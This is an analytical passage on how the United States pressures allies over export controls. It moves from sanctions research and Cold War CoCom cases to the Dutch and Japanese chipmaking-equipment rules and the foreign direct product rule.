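A more serious limitation is that none of the three groups deals with export controls. A government that lowers a trade barrier upsets its own protected industries but does not usually provoke a third country, whereas an ally that restricts exports to China may provoke China. Critics of Drezner's approach had already argued that trade disputes involve lower stakes than security disputes. Drezner replied that telling a state to rewrite its domestic laws is also a serious political demand, and that most of the cases in the older collection sought only modest changes. His reply is fair about the size of the demand, but it does not address retaliation by a third country.

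Cases about sensitive technology are rare in this literature. In one of the five threats in Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's collection, the United States threatened South Korea in 1975 during a dispute over its nuclear programme. They coded four of the five as complete successes. South Korea was an ally then, as it is now, but it relied on American military aid and was trying to acquire technology, whereas Washington is now asking it to withhold technology from another country.

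A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), was designed to include threats and covers more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid and sanctions threats, reports that Bapat and colleagues (2013) used TIES data and found threats of severe costs far more effective than others. This agrees with the worked example, in which a larger penalty lowers the probability needed for the ally to sign. But senders can threaten severe costs mainly against countries that already depend on them, so the finding may partly reflect that dependence.

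### When allies are supposed to help

Most research on sanctions treats allies as potential partners, which is also the role Washington wants them to play against China. Lisa Martin argued in 1992 that a great power can persuade others to join its sanctions by bearing heavy costs itself, which shows that it is serious. Drezner drew on this argument in his review of the literature. If Martin is right, Washington weakened its case to allies when it approved chip sales to China.

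Sanctions do not seem to succeed more often when the sender has partners. Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, noted that repeated statistical tests had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. One reason could be that senders look for help mainly in difficult cases. The result also depends on how these studies define success, as a concession by the target. Chip controls can achieve part of their purpose without a concession from Beijing, as long as China cannot get the hardware.

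Trade theory suggests that if a good is much the same whoever makes it, only a country or coalition with more than half of the supply can influence the terms on which others buy it. For lithography machines, that makes Dutch cooperation essential. But larger coalitions are harder to hold together, because each member can profit by quietly allowing the trade that the others have given up.

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Bryan Early found that American allies have often traded with states under American sanctions, mostly for commercial reasons. One of his case studies is the United Arab Emirates, whose traders supplied Iran. An ally may expect lenient treatment because the United States needs it for other purposes. In the worked example, this lowers *q*.

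Early's findings and Drezner's theory can both be right. Friendship may make an ally more willing to accept a demand and less afraid of punishment if it does not enforce the agreement. Early's evidence, however, concerns trade with countries such as Iran, which Emirati traders could join without a rare technology. A government can watch one lithography company more easily than thousands of trading firms.

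### How countries protect themselves from pressure

The statistics record how a government responds to a single threat. Over several years it can also make itself less vulnerable. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, worked out when this is worth the cost. Their model has one dominant economy, which they call the hegemon, and a number of other countries. It has three stages:

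1. Each government sets policies for its own firms. It can subsidise a domestic alternative to the hegemon's products or restrict the use of those products.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm can pay or change its behaviour, or it can lose access to everything the hegemon controls.
3. The firms decide, and production takes place.

A firm accepts the offer as long as complying costs less than losing access. The hegemon's power over the firm is therefore the difference between the firm's profits with and without access. In the basic model, the hegemon takes the whole difference. A foreign government that foresees this will care mainly about what its firms could earn without access, so it builds up the domestic alternative.

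Clayton and colleagues applied the basic model to financial services, which become more useful as more people use them. In this version, every other country bans the hegemon's service and relies on its own, and all countries, including the hegemon, end up worse off than if coercion had been impossible. They describe this complete separation as an extreme case, and their general model produces only a tendency toward separation.

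In the model, protecting itself in this way benefits a country in industries with large economies of scale, where a domestic supplier becomes better or cheaper as more firms use it. If one firm's choices had no effect on the productivity or prices of others, the best policy would be to do nothing. Chipmaking has such economies of scale, so countries have an incentive to protect themselves, but few could afford to act on it. A supplier ally could more realistically protect itself by finding other export markets or using fewer American parts.

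If the ally in the worked example does this and cuts the damage from the American penalty from 10 to 5, it will give in only if it believes the probability that Washington will carry out the threat is above 0.8, twice the original figure. A threat that succeeds this year can therefore make the next one less effective.

In the model, the hegemon also has a reason to restrain itself. If it promises to take only a limited share of the gains from access, other countries have less reason to leave, and in the basic model both sides do better than they would without the promise. Clayton and colleagues interpret institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind. A comparable promise on chips might specify in advance which foreign products Washington will claim authority over. The model assumes that the hegemon will keep its word, but an ally that has watched American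 tariffs change from month to month may not trust Washington to do so.

The amount of protection a country needs can be surprisingly small. Let *ω* be the share of a country's imports of some input that the hegemon controls, and let *σ* measure how easily one foreign supplier can replace another. If the hegemon cuts off its share, the price of the imported bundle rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1 / (*σ* − 1)).

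Clayton and colleagues use a *σ* of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. If the hegemon controls 90 percent of the imports, the price rises about 19-fold, and at 80 percent it rises about 8-fold. For goods and other services they use a *σ* of 6, and the corresponding increases are only about 58 and 38 percent. The hegemon therefore loses a lot of power when a small rival supplier enters a market it almost monopolises. Chips and lithography machines are hard to replace, so they probably behave more like financial services, although the headline estimates do not separate them from other goods.

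The economists estimated from 2019 data that financial services are an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. This suggests that a threat of financial sanctions, which the President can still make, could frighten an ally's companies more than a tariff would.

However, the largest estimates of American power do not apply to a dispute among allies. They are for a coalition that includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and assume that all its members cut off the target together. If the target were the Netherlands, the United States could hardly expect banks in the other euro countries to join in. The theory also includes only one hegemon that makes threats, so an ally never has to weigh an American penalty against a Chinese one.

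In the basic model, the hegemon pressures firms directly. In another paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compared this with pressuring governments. Pressuring a government loses some of the advantage of dealing with firms individually, but the government may be able to influence companies the hegemon cannot easily reach. Washington has the same choice with chip equipment, where it can apply the FDPR to ASML directly or press the Dutch government to act.

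### Tariffs as a stick and free trade as a carrot

*Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* (Becko, Grossman and Helpman, 2025) models how a large country can use tariffs to win political support. In the model, the large country sets a standard tariff and can offer free trade to small countries that align with it. Each small country aligns if the extra export income from free trade outweighs the disadvantages of aligning, which depend on its values, domestic politics and security.

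A tariff can therefore change the behaviour only of countries that are close to indifferent between aligning and not aligning, because firm friends would align anyway and firm opponents would still refuse. The best tariff for the large country depends heavily on how many countries are close to indifferent.

The economists measured alignment by how often countries voted with the United States or China in the UN General Assembly. Using votes from 1995 to 1998, when the United States had no equal, they first found that a tariff of 22.6 percent served American interests best, compared with 9.7 percent if Washington had cared only about economic gains. The higher tariff achieved little politically, as countries aligned with the United States made up 52.7 percent of the world economy under it and 50.7 percent under free trade.

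The second calculation used votes from 2021 to 2024 and added China as a competing power. The best American tariff fell to 12.4 percent, mainly because far fewer countries were now close to changing sides. Politics accounted for about a third of that tariff. China's best tariff was 7.0 percent. The model's results suggest that tariffs are less useful for gaining allies in a more divided world.

Malaysia voted with the United States on 23.7 percent of resolutions. Becko and colleagues also estimated that raising this share to 50.4 percent, the level of the marginal American ally, would cost about $13.5 billion, or 3.4 percent of Malaysia's national income. The estimate relies on a study of American aid to members of the UN Security Council, and the economists call the method crude. They used American military spending to estimate that South Korea's alignment is worth up to $26 billion to the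 United States.

These amounts don't measure what it would take to get a country to adopt an export control. A General Assembly vote is not binding and loses no company any customers, whereas an export control needs inspectors and reduces particular firms' sales. Japan's UN votes make it a borderline case of alignment with the United States, yet it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. A country's general sympathies may not predict much about its policy toward one industry.

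The model also leaves out cheating. A country is either aligned or not, and the large power always knows which, so no country can sign an agreement without enforcing it. The model also assumes that the large power keeps its promise of free trade with aligned countries. If the large power taxed aligned and non-aligned countries alike, they would earn the same from their exports and would have no economic reason to align.

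### How voters respond to foreign pressure

Neither model includes voters who resent being threatened. Political scientists call the usual worry the "rally-round-the-flag" effect, in which people support their government because a foreign power is attacking it. Drezner's literature review covers this effect and a second one involving business. Exporters lose money in a long dispute and want the government to give in, while industries that compete with imports may benefit from the dispute. A secondary tariff over chips would split the exporters. Dutch medicine makers would want the tariff lifted, but ASML would want to keep its Chinese customers.

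Survey experiments test the public's reaction more directly, by describing different threats to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit ran one in Israel for *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018). They first found that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank had increased hostility towards Europe and support for hardline policies. In the experiment, they varied the type of sanction and the country behind it. Respondents were likely to favour concessions only when they faced a comprehensive boycott by a key strategic ally.

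This gives Drezner's theory some support, because the sender's identity mattered. It also suggests that mild pressure from a friend may be worse than none. But a dispute over chips might provoke less anger, because few voters anywhere feel as strongly about lithography machines as Israelis do about the West Bank. That may change once politicians present the dispute as a question of national independence, as the Dutch trade minister did in November 2026.

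Secrecy can reduce the risk of a backlash. Drezner noted that governments prefer to hide that they have given in to a threat, and that the countries making threats often keep quiet to avoid embarrassing an old ally. A private demand lets a government present a new export control as its own decision. A deadline written into American law, such as the one in the MATCH Act, makes that much harder.

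## Cold War export controls: how the United States pressed its allies

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that met in Paris. CoCom kept almost all its business secret, so Washington could press an ally there without the public finding out. Washington also publicly threatened to withdraw aid in 1951, to cut European companies off from American technology in 1982, and to close the American market to a Japanese and a Norwegian company in 1987 and 1988.

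### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no founding treaty and may never have had a written agreement. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, describes it as probably a "gentlemen's agreement". The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, and Japan joined in 1953. According to *The United States Defiant* (Mastanduno, 1991), the committee eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

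The members kept one list of munitions, one of nuclear goods and one of industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and machine tools. They argued mostly about the industrial list. It covered goods that members would not sell to communist countries without permission, goods they would sell only in limited quantities, and goods they could sell if they monitored the buyer and reported the sale. Each government enforced the rules under its own law.

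A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could have its government ask CoCom for an exception. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a sale, but refusals were rare. In 1977 CoCom turned down 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected in 30 of the 31 cases. American companies also used the procedure most, partly because they led the world in computers, and received 500 of the 1,035 exceptions approved in 1978. European officials told OTA that this was hypocritical.

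A government could also invoke its national interest and go ahead with an export that CoCom had refused. An American official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years. That low number is weak evidence of compliance, because governments more often kept awkward cases from CoCom.

### The Battle Act of 1951

Congress tied American aid to export controls in the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle. If a government knowingly allowed listed goods to go to the Soviet bloc, the United States would end all military, economic and financial aid to that country. The Act allowed no exception for weapons or nuclear materials. For other strategic goods, the President could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, but he had to give Congress his reasons.

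Allies that defied the United States risked a large penalty, the loss of American aid. In 1949 that aid came to almost $6.3 billion for Western Europe, more than three times the region's total trade with Eastern Europe. But it was doubtful whether any president would carry out the threat.

In December 1952, Truman had to decide whether to cut off aid to Britain, France and Italy, which had shipped $2.5 million of embargoed goods, including forging machines, ball bearings and locomotives. He continued the aid, telling Congress in a letter (Truman Library, 1952) that ending it would endanger a $25 billion American investment in Western defence. He also expected a cutoff to backfire, because American aid had helped these countries buy less from Eastern Europe and so resist Soviet demands for strategic goods in exchange. He had already made exceptions for the Netherlands, for Italy, and for Denmark,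 which had let a tanker go to the Soviet Union.

The European companies had promised these goods before the American embargo list took effect in January 1952, and many had already received timber, grain or coal in return. Washington asked the governments to freeze such deliveries while both sides reviewed them. Under this pressure, the governments agreed to cancel about a quarter of the outstanding deliveries.

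The United States never cut off any country's aid under the Battle Act. OTA could not tell whether this was because the Act had discouraged trade or because presidents wanted to avoid a confrontation. It noted that American officials sometimes approved a CoCom exception to avoid punishing an ally. The State Department also published details of the offending shipments, which may have deterred a few others.

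The length of CoCom's embargo list gives a rough idea of how far the allies were willing to go. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated it from national control lists and interviews:

| Date | Circumstances | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | Members agree on CoCom's framework | 86 |
| November 1951 | Korean War | 270 |
| January 1952 | Korean War | 285 |
| March 1954 | Fighting in Korea over | 265 |
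| August 1954 | After that year's review of the list | 170 |
| March 1958 | Before the next review | 181 |
| July 1958 | After that review | 118 |
| March 1976 | After the 1974–75 review | 149 |

The list had reached 270 items within weeks of Truman signing the Battle Act in October 1951, so the Act can explain little of the growth. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, is a better explanation, although earlier aid laws contained similar conditions and may have contributed.

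The 1954 cuts to the CoCom list are harder to explain if aid secured the allies' compliance. American aid to Western Europe was still about $2.9 billion that year, compared with $2.0 billion of trade with the East. Washington could therefore apply much the same pressure as before, but the fighting in Korea had stopped and the allies wanted a shorter list. Mastanduno writes that the Eisenhower administration considered extending American controls to exports to Western Europe, then accepted a compromise. CoCom relaxed its controls again in 1957 and 1958. The United States kept its own controls close to their wartime level, so American companies could not make sales that were open to their European competitors.

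### The sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline

The United States tried twice to block Soviet pipelines. The first time, in November 1962, it asked its allies not to sell the Soviet Union large steel pipes for the Friendship oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It made the request through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom, the allies' export control committee. West Germany, which was more exposed to American pressure than the others, forced its companies to cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and the United States could not stop Italy or Japan from selling similar pipe. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

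The larger dispute began after Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. Reagan responded by banning American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment for oil and gas. The main target was a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors that European companies had agreed to supply (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

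The original ban did not cover European companies that used General Electric's technology under licence. A second Congressional Research Service (1982) paper identified four: AEG-Kanis in West Germany, John Brown in Britain, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and Alsthom-Atlantique in France. Alsthom could make the rotors itself. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making equipment to American designs. The legal claim resembled today's foreign direct product rule (FDPR), but it also applied to contracts already signed.

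West European governments had strong reasons to refuse. In the intelligence estimate *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline*, the CIA said they saw Soviet gas as a fairly cheap substitute for uncertain Middle Eastern oil and the equipment orders as a way to reduce unemployment. They were also angry that Washington was telling companies on their territory what to do. The European Community (1982) formally protested on 12 August, and its governments argued that the rules broke international law.

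France ordered its companies to honour their contracts, and Britain used its statutory powers to do the same. This left companies with no safe choice. John Brown, for example, had to either disobey the British government or risk losing its American supplies. The French and British orders were a forerunner of the European Union's current countermeasures.

In late August 1982, the French freighter Borodine left Le Havre for Riga with three compressors on board. The United States immediately banned exports of American goods and technology to the compressors' manufacturers, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, according to *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.* (1982), a press report in the Papers Past archive. *Dresser Industries*, a law review article on the case, points out that Dresser France belonged to a company in Dallas. The United States was therefore punishing an American-owned business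 that was following French orders.

Reagan lifted the December and June measures on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He announced that, in return, the allies would strengthen CoCom's controls, coordinate their export credits and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. France denied that it was a party to the agreement. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that she welcomed both the end of the "heavy penalties" on British companies and the talks on a common policy (Hansard, *Soviet pipeline sanctions*). The Europeans kept their contracts and built the pipeline.

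It is hard to credit the sanctions with the later tightening of CoCom. A high-level meeting in January 1982, described in the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, began a review of the industrial list and called for equally effective national enforcement. Reagan extended the ban to European companies five months later.

One weakness of the American position was that Washington had resumed its own grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 but was asking European companies to give up business there. European officials had told OTA two years earlier that a wheat embargo would hurt Moscow more than a technology embargo. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (2019) concludes that a government imposing sanctions needs to show that it will accept costs itself.

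The United States had more success when it applied pressure less publicly. During the 1980s, American officials threatened to delay or refuse exports of American computers and electronics to individual countries and companies. Mastanduno credits this campaign with strengthening CoCom controls and persuading Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Spain and Australia to tighten their own. He also found considerable evidence that, by the middle of the decade, foreign companies were moving away from American suppliers in the sectors the controls affected most. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of self-protection.

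### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the American market

In 1981 a Soviet importer, Tekmashimport, set out to buy advanced machine tools through KGB agents and trading companies, as Bown (2023) recounts. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. A shipyard in Leningrad used them to make quieter submarine propellers, and NATO then found the submarines harder to track.

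Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study comparing CoCom with today's controls on China, the company changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. France's weak enforcement had given a Japanese company a reason to break the rules. France later defended its sale by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

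The story became public in 1987, when many Americans already resented Japan's exports of cars, steel and chips. Congress began considering trade penalties that summer, and by September the State Department (1987) was writing position papers on them. In April 1988 House and Senate negotiators agreed on three-year bans. Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, called this "deplorable" because Japan had already punished the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

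Congress passed the penalties in August 1988 as part of a large trade act, and Reagan put them into effect that December. His order, in the notes to the U.S. Code, banned imports of products of Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, and banned those companies and their parent companies from selling to the US government. Toshiba could therefore keep selling televisions and laptops to American consumers, a much larger business than machine tools. Even the narrow import ban caused problems for American manufacturers. One of them asked for an exception because it could not find another supplier of spare parts.

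Both countries tightened their laws before the bans took effect. In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal strategic exports from three years to five, and in December Norway passed a new export control law. The timing suggests that the threat of the bans mattered more than the bans themselves, which is consistent with Drezner's statistics on American trade threats. But both countries neighbour Russia and had their own reasons to worry about quieter Soviet submarines, so it is impossible to know how much they would have done without pressure from Congress.

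Congress also wrote a general rule for future cases. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as amended in 1988, the President must impose sanctions for two to five years on a foreign company whose violation of multilateral controls seriously harms the strategic balance, and the sanctions can also cover its parent and affiliates. A separate provision, *Import sanctions for export violations*, lets the President restrict imports from anyone who violates American national security export controls. The provision was still in the US Code in January 2026, but it refers to a section of the 1979 Act that Congress has repealed.

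The Toshiba and Kongsberg case is the closest Cold War precedent for the secondary tariff proposed in 2025, because Washington used access to American buyers to enforce export controls. But Congress punished named companies, whereas a secondary tariff would fall on all of a country's exporters. Also, Japan and Norway had already accepted the rule that their companies broke, so they could respond by enforcing it properly. A tariff on Dutch goods would be meant to make the Netherlands accept a rule it had rejected, and the 1988 penalties provide little evidence about whether that would work.

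### Why CoCom lasted

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether American threats or a shared fear of the Soviet Union held CoCom together. OTA thought American economic power had been decisive at first. But by 1979 aid had ended and trade with the East had grown, and OTA judged that the United States had lost whatever leverage it once had. The allies still wanted to keep the committee. West German officials thought it necessary for stopping strategic exports, and it gave Japan a convenient excuse to refuse when China or the Soviet Union asked to buy something sensitive.

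Archival records also suggest that the United States did not simply coerce its allies. In a review of Ian Jackson's *The Economic Cold War*, Milward (2002) wrote that government records showed that decisions on what to embargo were genuinely collective and that Britain was a surprisingly influential intermediary. The United States needed a prosperous Western Europe, so it did not enforce embargoes that threatened European growth. Truman used the same reasoning in his letter.

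In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Martin put more weight on pressure, arguing that states often impose joint sanctions because one of them uses persuasion, threats and promises on the others. The evidence for this is strongest outside CoCom's membership. In the 1950s, Washington used the threat of economic sanctions to back its confidential arrangements with Sweden and Switzerland.

Some threats among CoCom members may have gone unrecorded. In 1973 a West German company planned to build a nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain objected in CoCom. West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing that supply. The project collapsed in 1976, officially because of a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin, but many observers suspected that American objections were the real reason.

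Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the United States and its allies built effective cooperation on export controls between 1949 and 1990. In his 1991 article, he writes that the United States "managed to convince" its allies to support a broad embargo during the Korean War, but that their support faded once the war ended. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, adds that West European governments never restricted trade as much as their stated view of Soviet aims implied they should, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences.

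Fear of the Soviet Union explains the broad pattern of allied export controls better than American threats do. The embargo list grew when war seemed close and shrank when the danger receded, even though American aid was large in both periods. Threats were more useful for narrower purposes, such as getting some old contracts cancelled, getting neutral countries to comply, and getting members to enforce rules they had already accepted.

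The Soviet Union acquired Western technology despite the agreement among the members. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western items in the country's possession. In 1978, a Pentagon official had estimated that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy was a bigger obstacle than the controls because it was bad at copying and spreading the technology it acquired.

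### How today's allies differ

The United States is better placed now than during the Cold War in one respect, because the Dutch government alone can cut off the supply of EUV machines. European officials told OTA in 1979 that no Western country had a monopoly on any technology, so the Soviet Union could always buy from someone else. British, Italian and Japanese pipe makers had shown this in 1962.

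Most of the other differences from the Cold War make alignment harder now. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at the same time, but Washington now negotiates with each government separately, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. The Soviet army also stood on West Germany's border, whereas the Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. South Korea and Taiwan worry that siding openly with Washington could provoke China.

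Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade. By contrast, *Hard Then, Harder Now* identifies China as the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium and germanium, while the Soviet Union had few comparable ways to retaliate.

The early CoCom members depended on the United States for both economic recovery and defence. In 1952 Britain could grow only 40 percent of its food and was short of the dollars to buy the rest. Many of today's supplier allies still rely on American military protection, but they are rich and receive no comparable economic aid, so Washington has to threaten their trade instead.

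## Chipmaking equipment: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea from 2018 to 2025

In the pipeline dispute of 1982, the United States claimed authority over compressors that European companies had built to American designs. It now makes a similar claim over chipmaking equipment, and between 2018 and 2025 that claim became part of its bargaining with three allied supplier countries. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own controls and kept most licensing decisions. South Korean companies came under direct American licensing for their advanced memory and their factories in China.

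### How American law claims a foreign-made machine

A product can fall under American export law without needing an American licence. Under the August 2026 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the product, and then whether the particular shipment needs a licence. The regulations can cover a machine assembled abroad because it contains American parts or because of how it was made.

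The de minimis rule deals with the parts. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, give this formula:

American share = (value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished product) × 100

If the result is above 25 percent, the regulations cover the product for most destinations, including China. The threshold is 10 percent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* that American parts count as controlled only if they would themselves need a licence for the same destination. Ordinary screws and cables usually do not count.

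The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) depends on how a good is made and has no percentage threshold. It covers certain foreign goods that companies make directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of such technology. A plant qualifies if even one "major component" is such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The FDPR is a family of rules, each of which applies only to particular combinations of product, buyer and destination.

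In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two rules for chipmaking equipment, which also cover a machine that merely contains a component from a factory that uses American tools. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), exporters should presume that any chip was made with at least one American tool, because these tools are so common in chip factories. A single chip inside a machine is therefore a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

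Suppose a Dutch company assembles an advanced immersion lithography machine worth $60 million, with $9 million of controlled American parts, for a customer in China. American law applies as follows:

1. **Share of parts.** The American share is 9 ÷ 60, or 15 percent. This is below 25 percent, so the ordinary de minimis rule does not cover the machine.
2. **American chips.** Since December 2024 the threshold has been zero for this class of machine if it contains a listed American chip and is going to China. One such chip in the control electronics is enough.
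3. **Production.** If the company replaces that chip with a Taiwanese one, the FDPR still applies, because the Taiwanese factory used an American etching machine.
4. **Knowledge.** The seller must know, or have reason to know, that the machine is going to China. Here it obviously does.
5. **Exemption.** The machine needs no American licence if the company shipping it is located in one of 33 listed countries and has no Chinese parent. The Netherlands is on the list, so the decision belongs to the Dutch government.

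However, if the company's subsidiary in Malaysia ships the same machine, it needs an American licence, because Malaysia is not on the list, unless Malaysia has "equivalent" controls. BIS defines these as having the item on the national control list and applying the same policy when reviewing licences.

A company that ignores the FDPR risks fines, seizure of its assets and loss of access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an administrative fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation can lead to prison. The largest FDPR penalty Hamamoto discusses is Seagate's $300 million settlement over its sale of hard disk drives to Huawei.

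Seagate has its main offices in California, so its case is little evidence of how Washington would treat a Dutch company. ASML could hardly build machines without light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. But cutting off that supply would also hurt American chipmakers, so ASML has some reason to doubt that Washington would do it.

### The EUV licence that the Netherlands did not renew

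In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The licence expired in mid-2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. EUV equipment was already on the Wassenaar control list, so the Dutch needed no new law to stop the sale.

In January 2020, Reuters described the American campaign, citing unnamed sources. American officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but a Commerce Department audit found that the machine's American content was below 25 percent. They then lobbied the Dutch government for months. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

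The timing suggests that this lobbying mattered. But an intelligence report influences a government by changing what it believes about its own security, so it is unclear how much the Dutch were responding to American pressure and how much they were acting on their own judgement. The case does show that Washington could get a major restriction without claiming legal authority over the machine or publicly threatening tariffs. The Dutch also had little to reverse, since ASML had never delivered an EUV machine to China.

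### The understanding of January 2023

Allen and Goldston recount that after the American controls of October 2022 took effect, one American official told Reuters they would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined. On 27 January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington. None of the three governments published the terms, so outsiders can compare the later Dutch and Japanese rules with American law but not with what the two countries had promised.

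| Rule | In force | Equipment that now needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 23 July 2023 | 23 types, for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection |
| Netherlands, first rule | 1 September 2023 | ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, and some deposition equipment |
| Netherlands, first extension | 7 September 2024 | Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
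| Netherlands, second extension | 1 April 2025 | More types of measuring and inspection equipment |

Both governments controlled types of equipment without naming China as the target, which left several gaps compared with the American system. One gap, which Kevin Wolf identified in his Senate testimony of February 2023, was that the allies would not specifically control goods for companies in China that make chipmaking equipment. A Japanese supplier could therefore lose a sale to an advanced Chinese chip factory but still sell components to a Chinese firm hoping to replace Japanese machines with its own.

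Countries that control the same equipment can also get different results, depending on how their officials review licence applications. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial, whereas BIS generally does.

Servicing was the largest gap. ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's biggest equipment maker, keep engineers at customers' factories. ChinaTalk reports that in 2026 both companies could still service advanced machines in Chinese factories, including types they could no longer sell there. American toolmakers could not. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, however, says that the allies have taken "often discreet steps" to restrict both supplies and servicing, partly because of American pressure. Both accounts may be right if the governments have quietly limited some work without banning it. But discreet steps are hard to check, and a Chinese factory can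 plan around a restriction more easily if its suppliers' engineers are still on site.

The evidence for American influence on these rules is strong. The Dutch and Japanese governments acted within a year of the American controls, after joint talks, and on much of the same equipment. Park writes that the United States persuaded Japan after a surge in equipment exports to China. Both governments accepted a real risk of retaliation. According to Park, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried about Beijing's reaction and the loss of Chinese customers. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that "China won't just swallow this".

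There is also evidence that the Dutch and Japanese governments made their own judgement. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told the newspaper NRC in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures exactly. In her letter to parliament of 8 March 2023, she said the controls would keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, prevent unwanted dependence on other countries and preserve the Dutch lead in technology. Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, described the Japanese rule as a way to prevent military use and denied that it was aimed at any one country.

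A minister would probably give such reasons with or without pressure from Washington. The content of the rules is better evidence, because a government that was simply giving in would have had little reason to leave out servicing and named buyers. American pressure probably explains why both governments acted in 2023, and their own commercial and legal concerns explain much of what they left out.

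Washington kept pressing after the Dutch rule took effect. ASML had licences to deliver some restricted machines until the end of 2023, but the Dutch government partly revoked one licence shortly before the deadline. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked for the shipments to stop. The revocation is one of the clearer signs of American influence, since the Dutch government had already approved those deliveries.

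### The threat of 2024 and the December exemption

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. This was a market-access threat, because a company that defied the rule could lose access to American components and software. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that a draft of the new American rule would exempt equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. In September Bloomberg reported that China was putting pressure on Japan too, with officials warning of severe economic retaliation, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

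The Dutch government announced its first extension on 6 September 2024. Trade minister Reinette Klever said she had acted for security reasons, because technological advances had made exporting these machines riskier. The Dutch also had a legal reason to act. Since late 2023, BIS had set the de minimis threshold at zero for this class of immersion machine when a customer would use it to make advanced logic chips, unless the country of export had the machine on its own control list.

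Japan already met that condition, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security footnote. Once the Netherlands met it too, ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export the two older models. The Dutch government thus regained control over these exports by adopting a restriction the Americans wanted. Regaining control may have mattered to the Dutch as much as the July threat or the security risk, and their decision is consistent with all three explanations.

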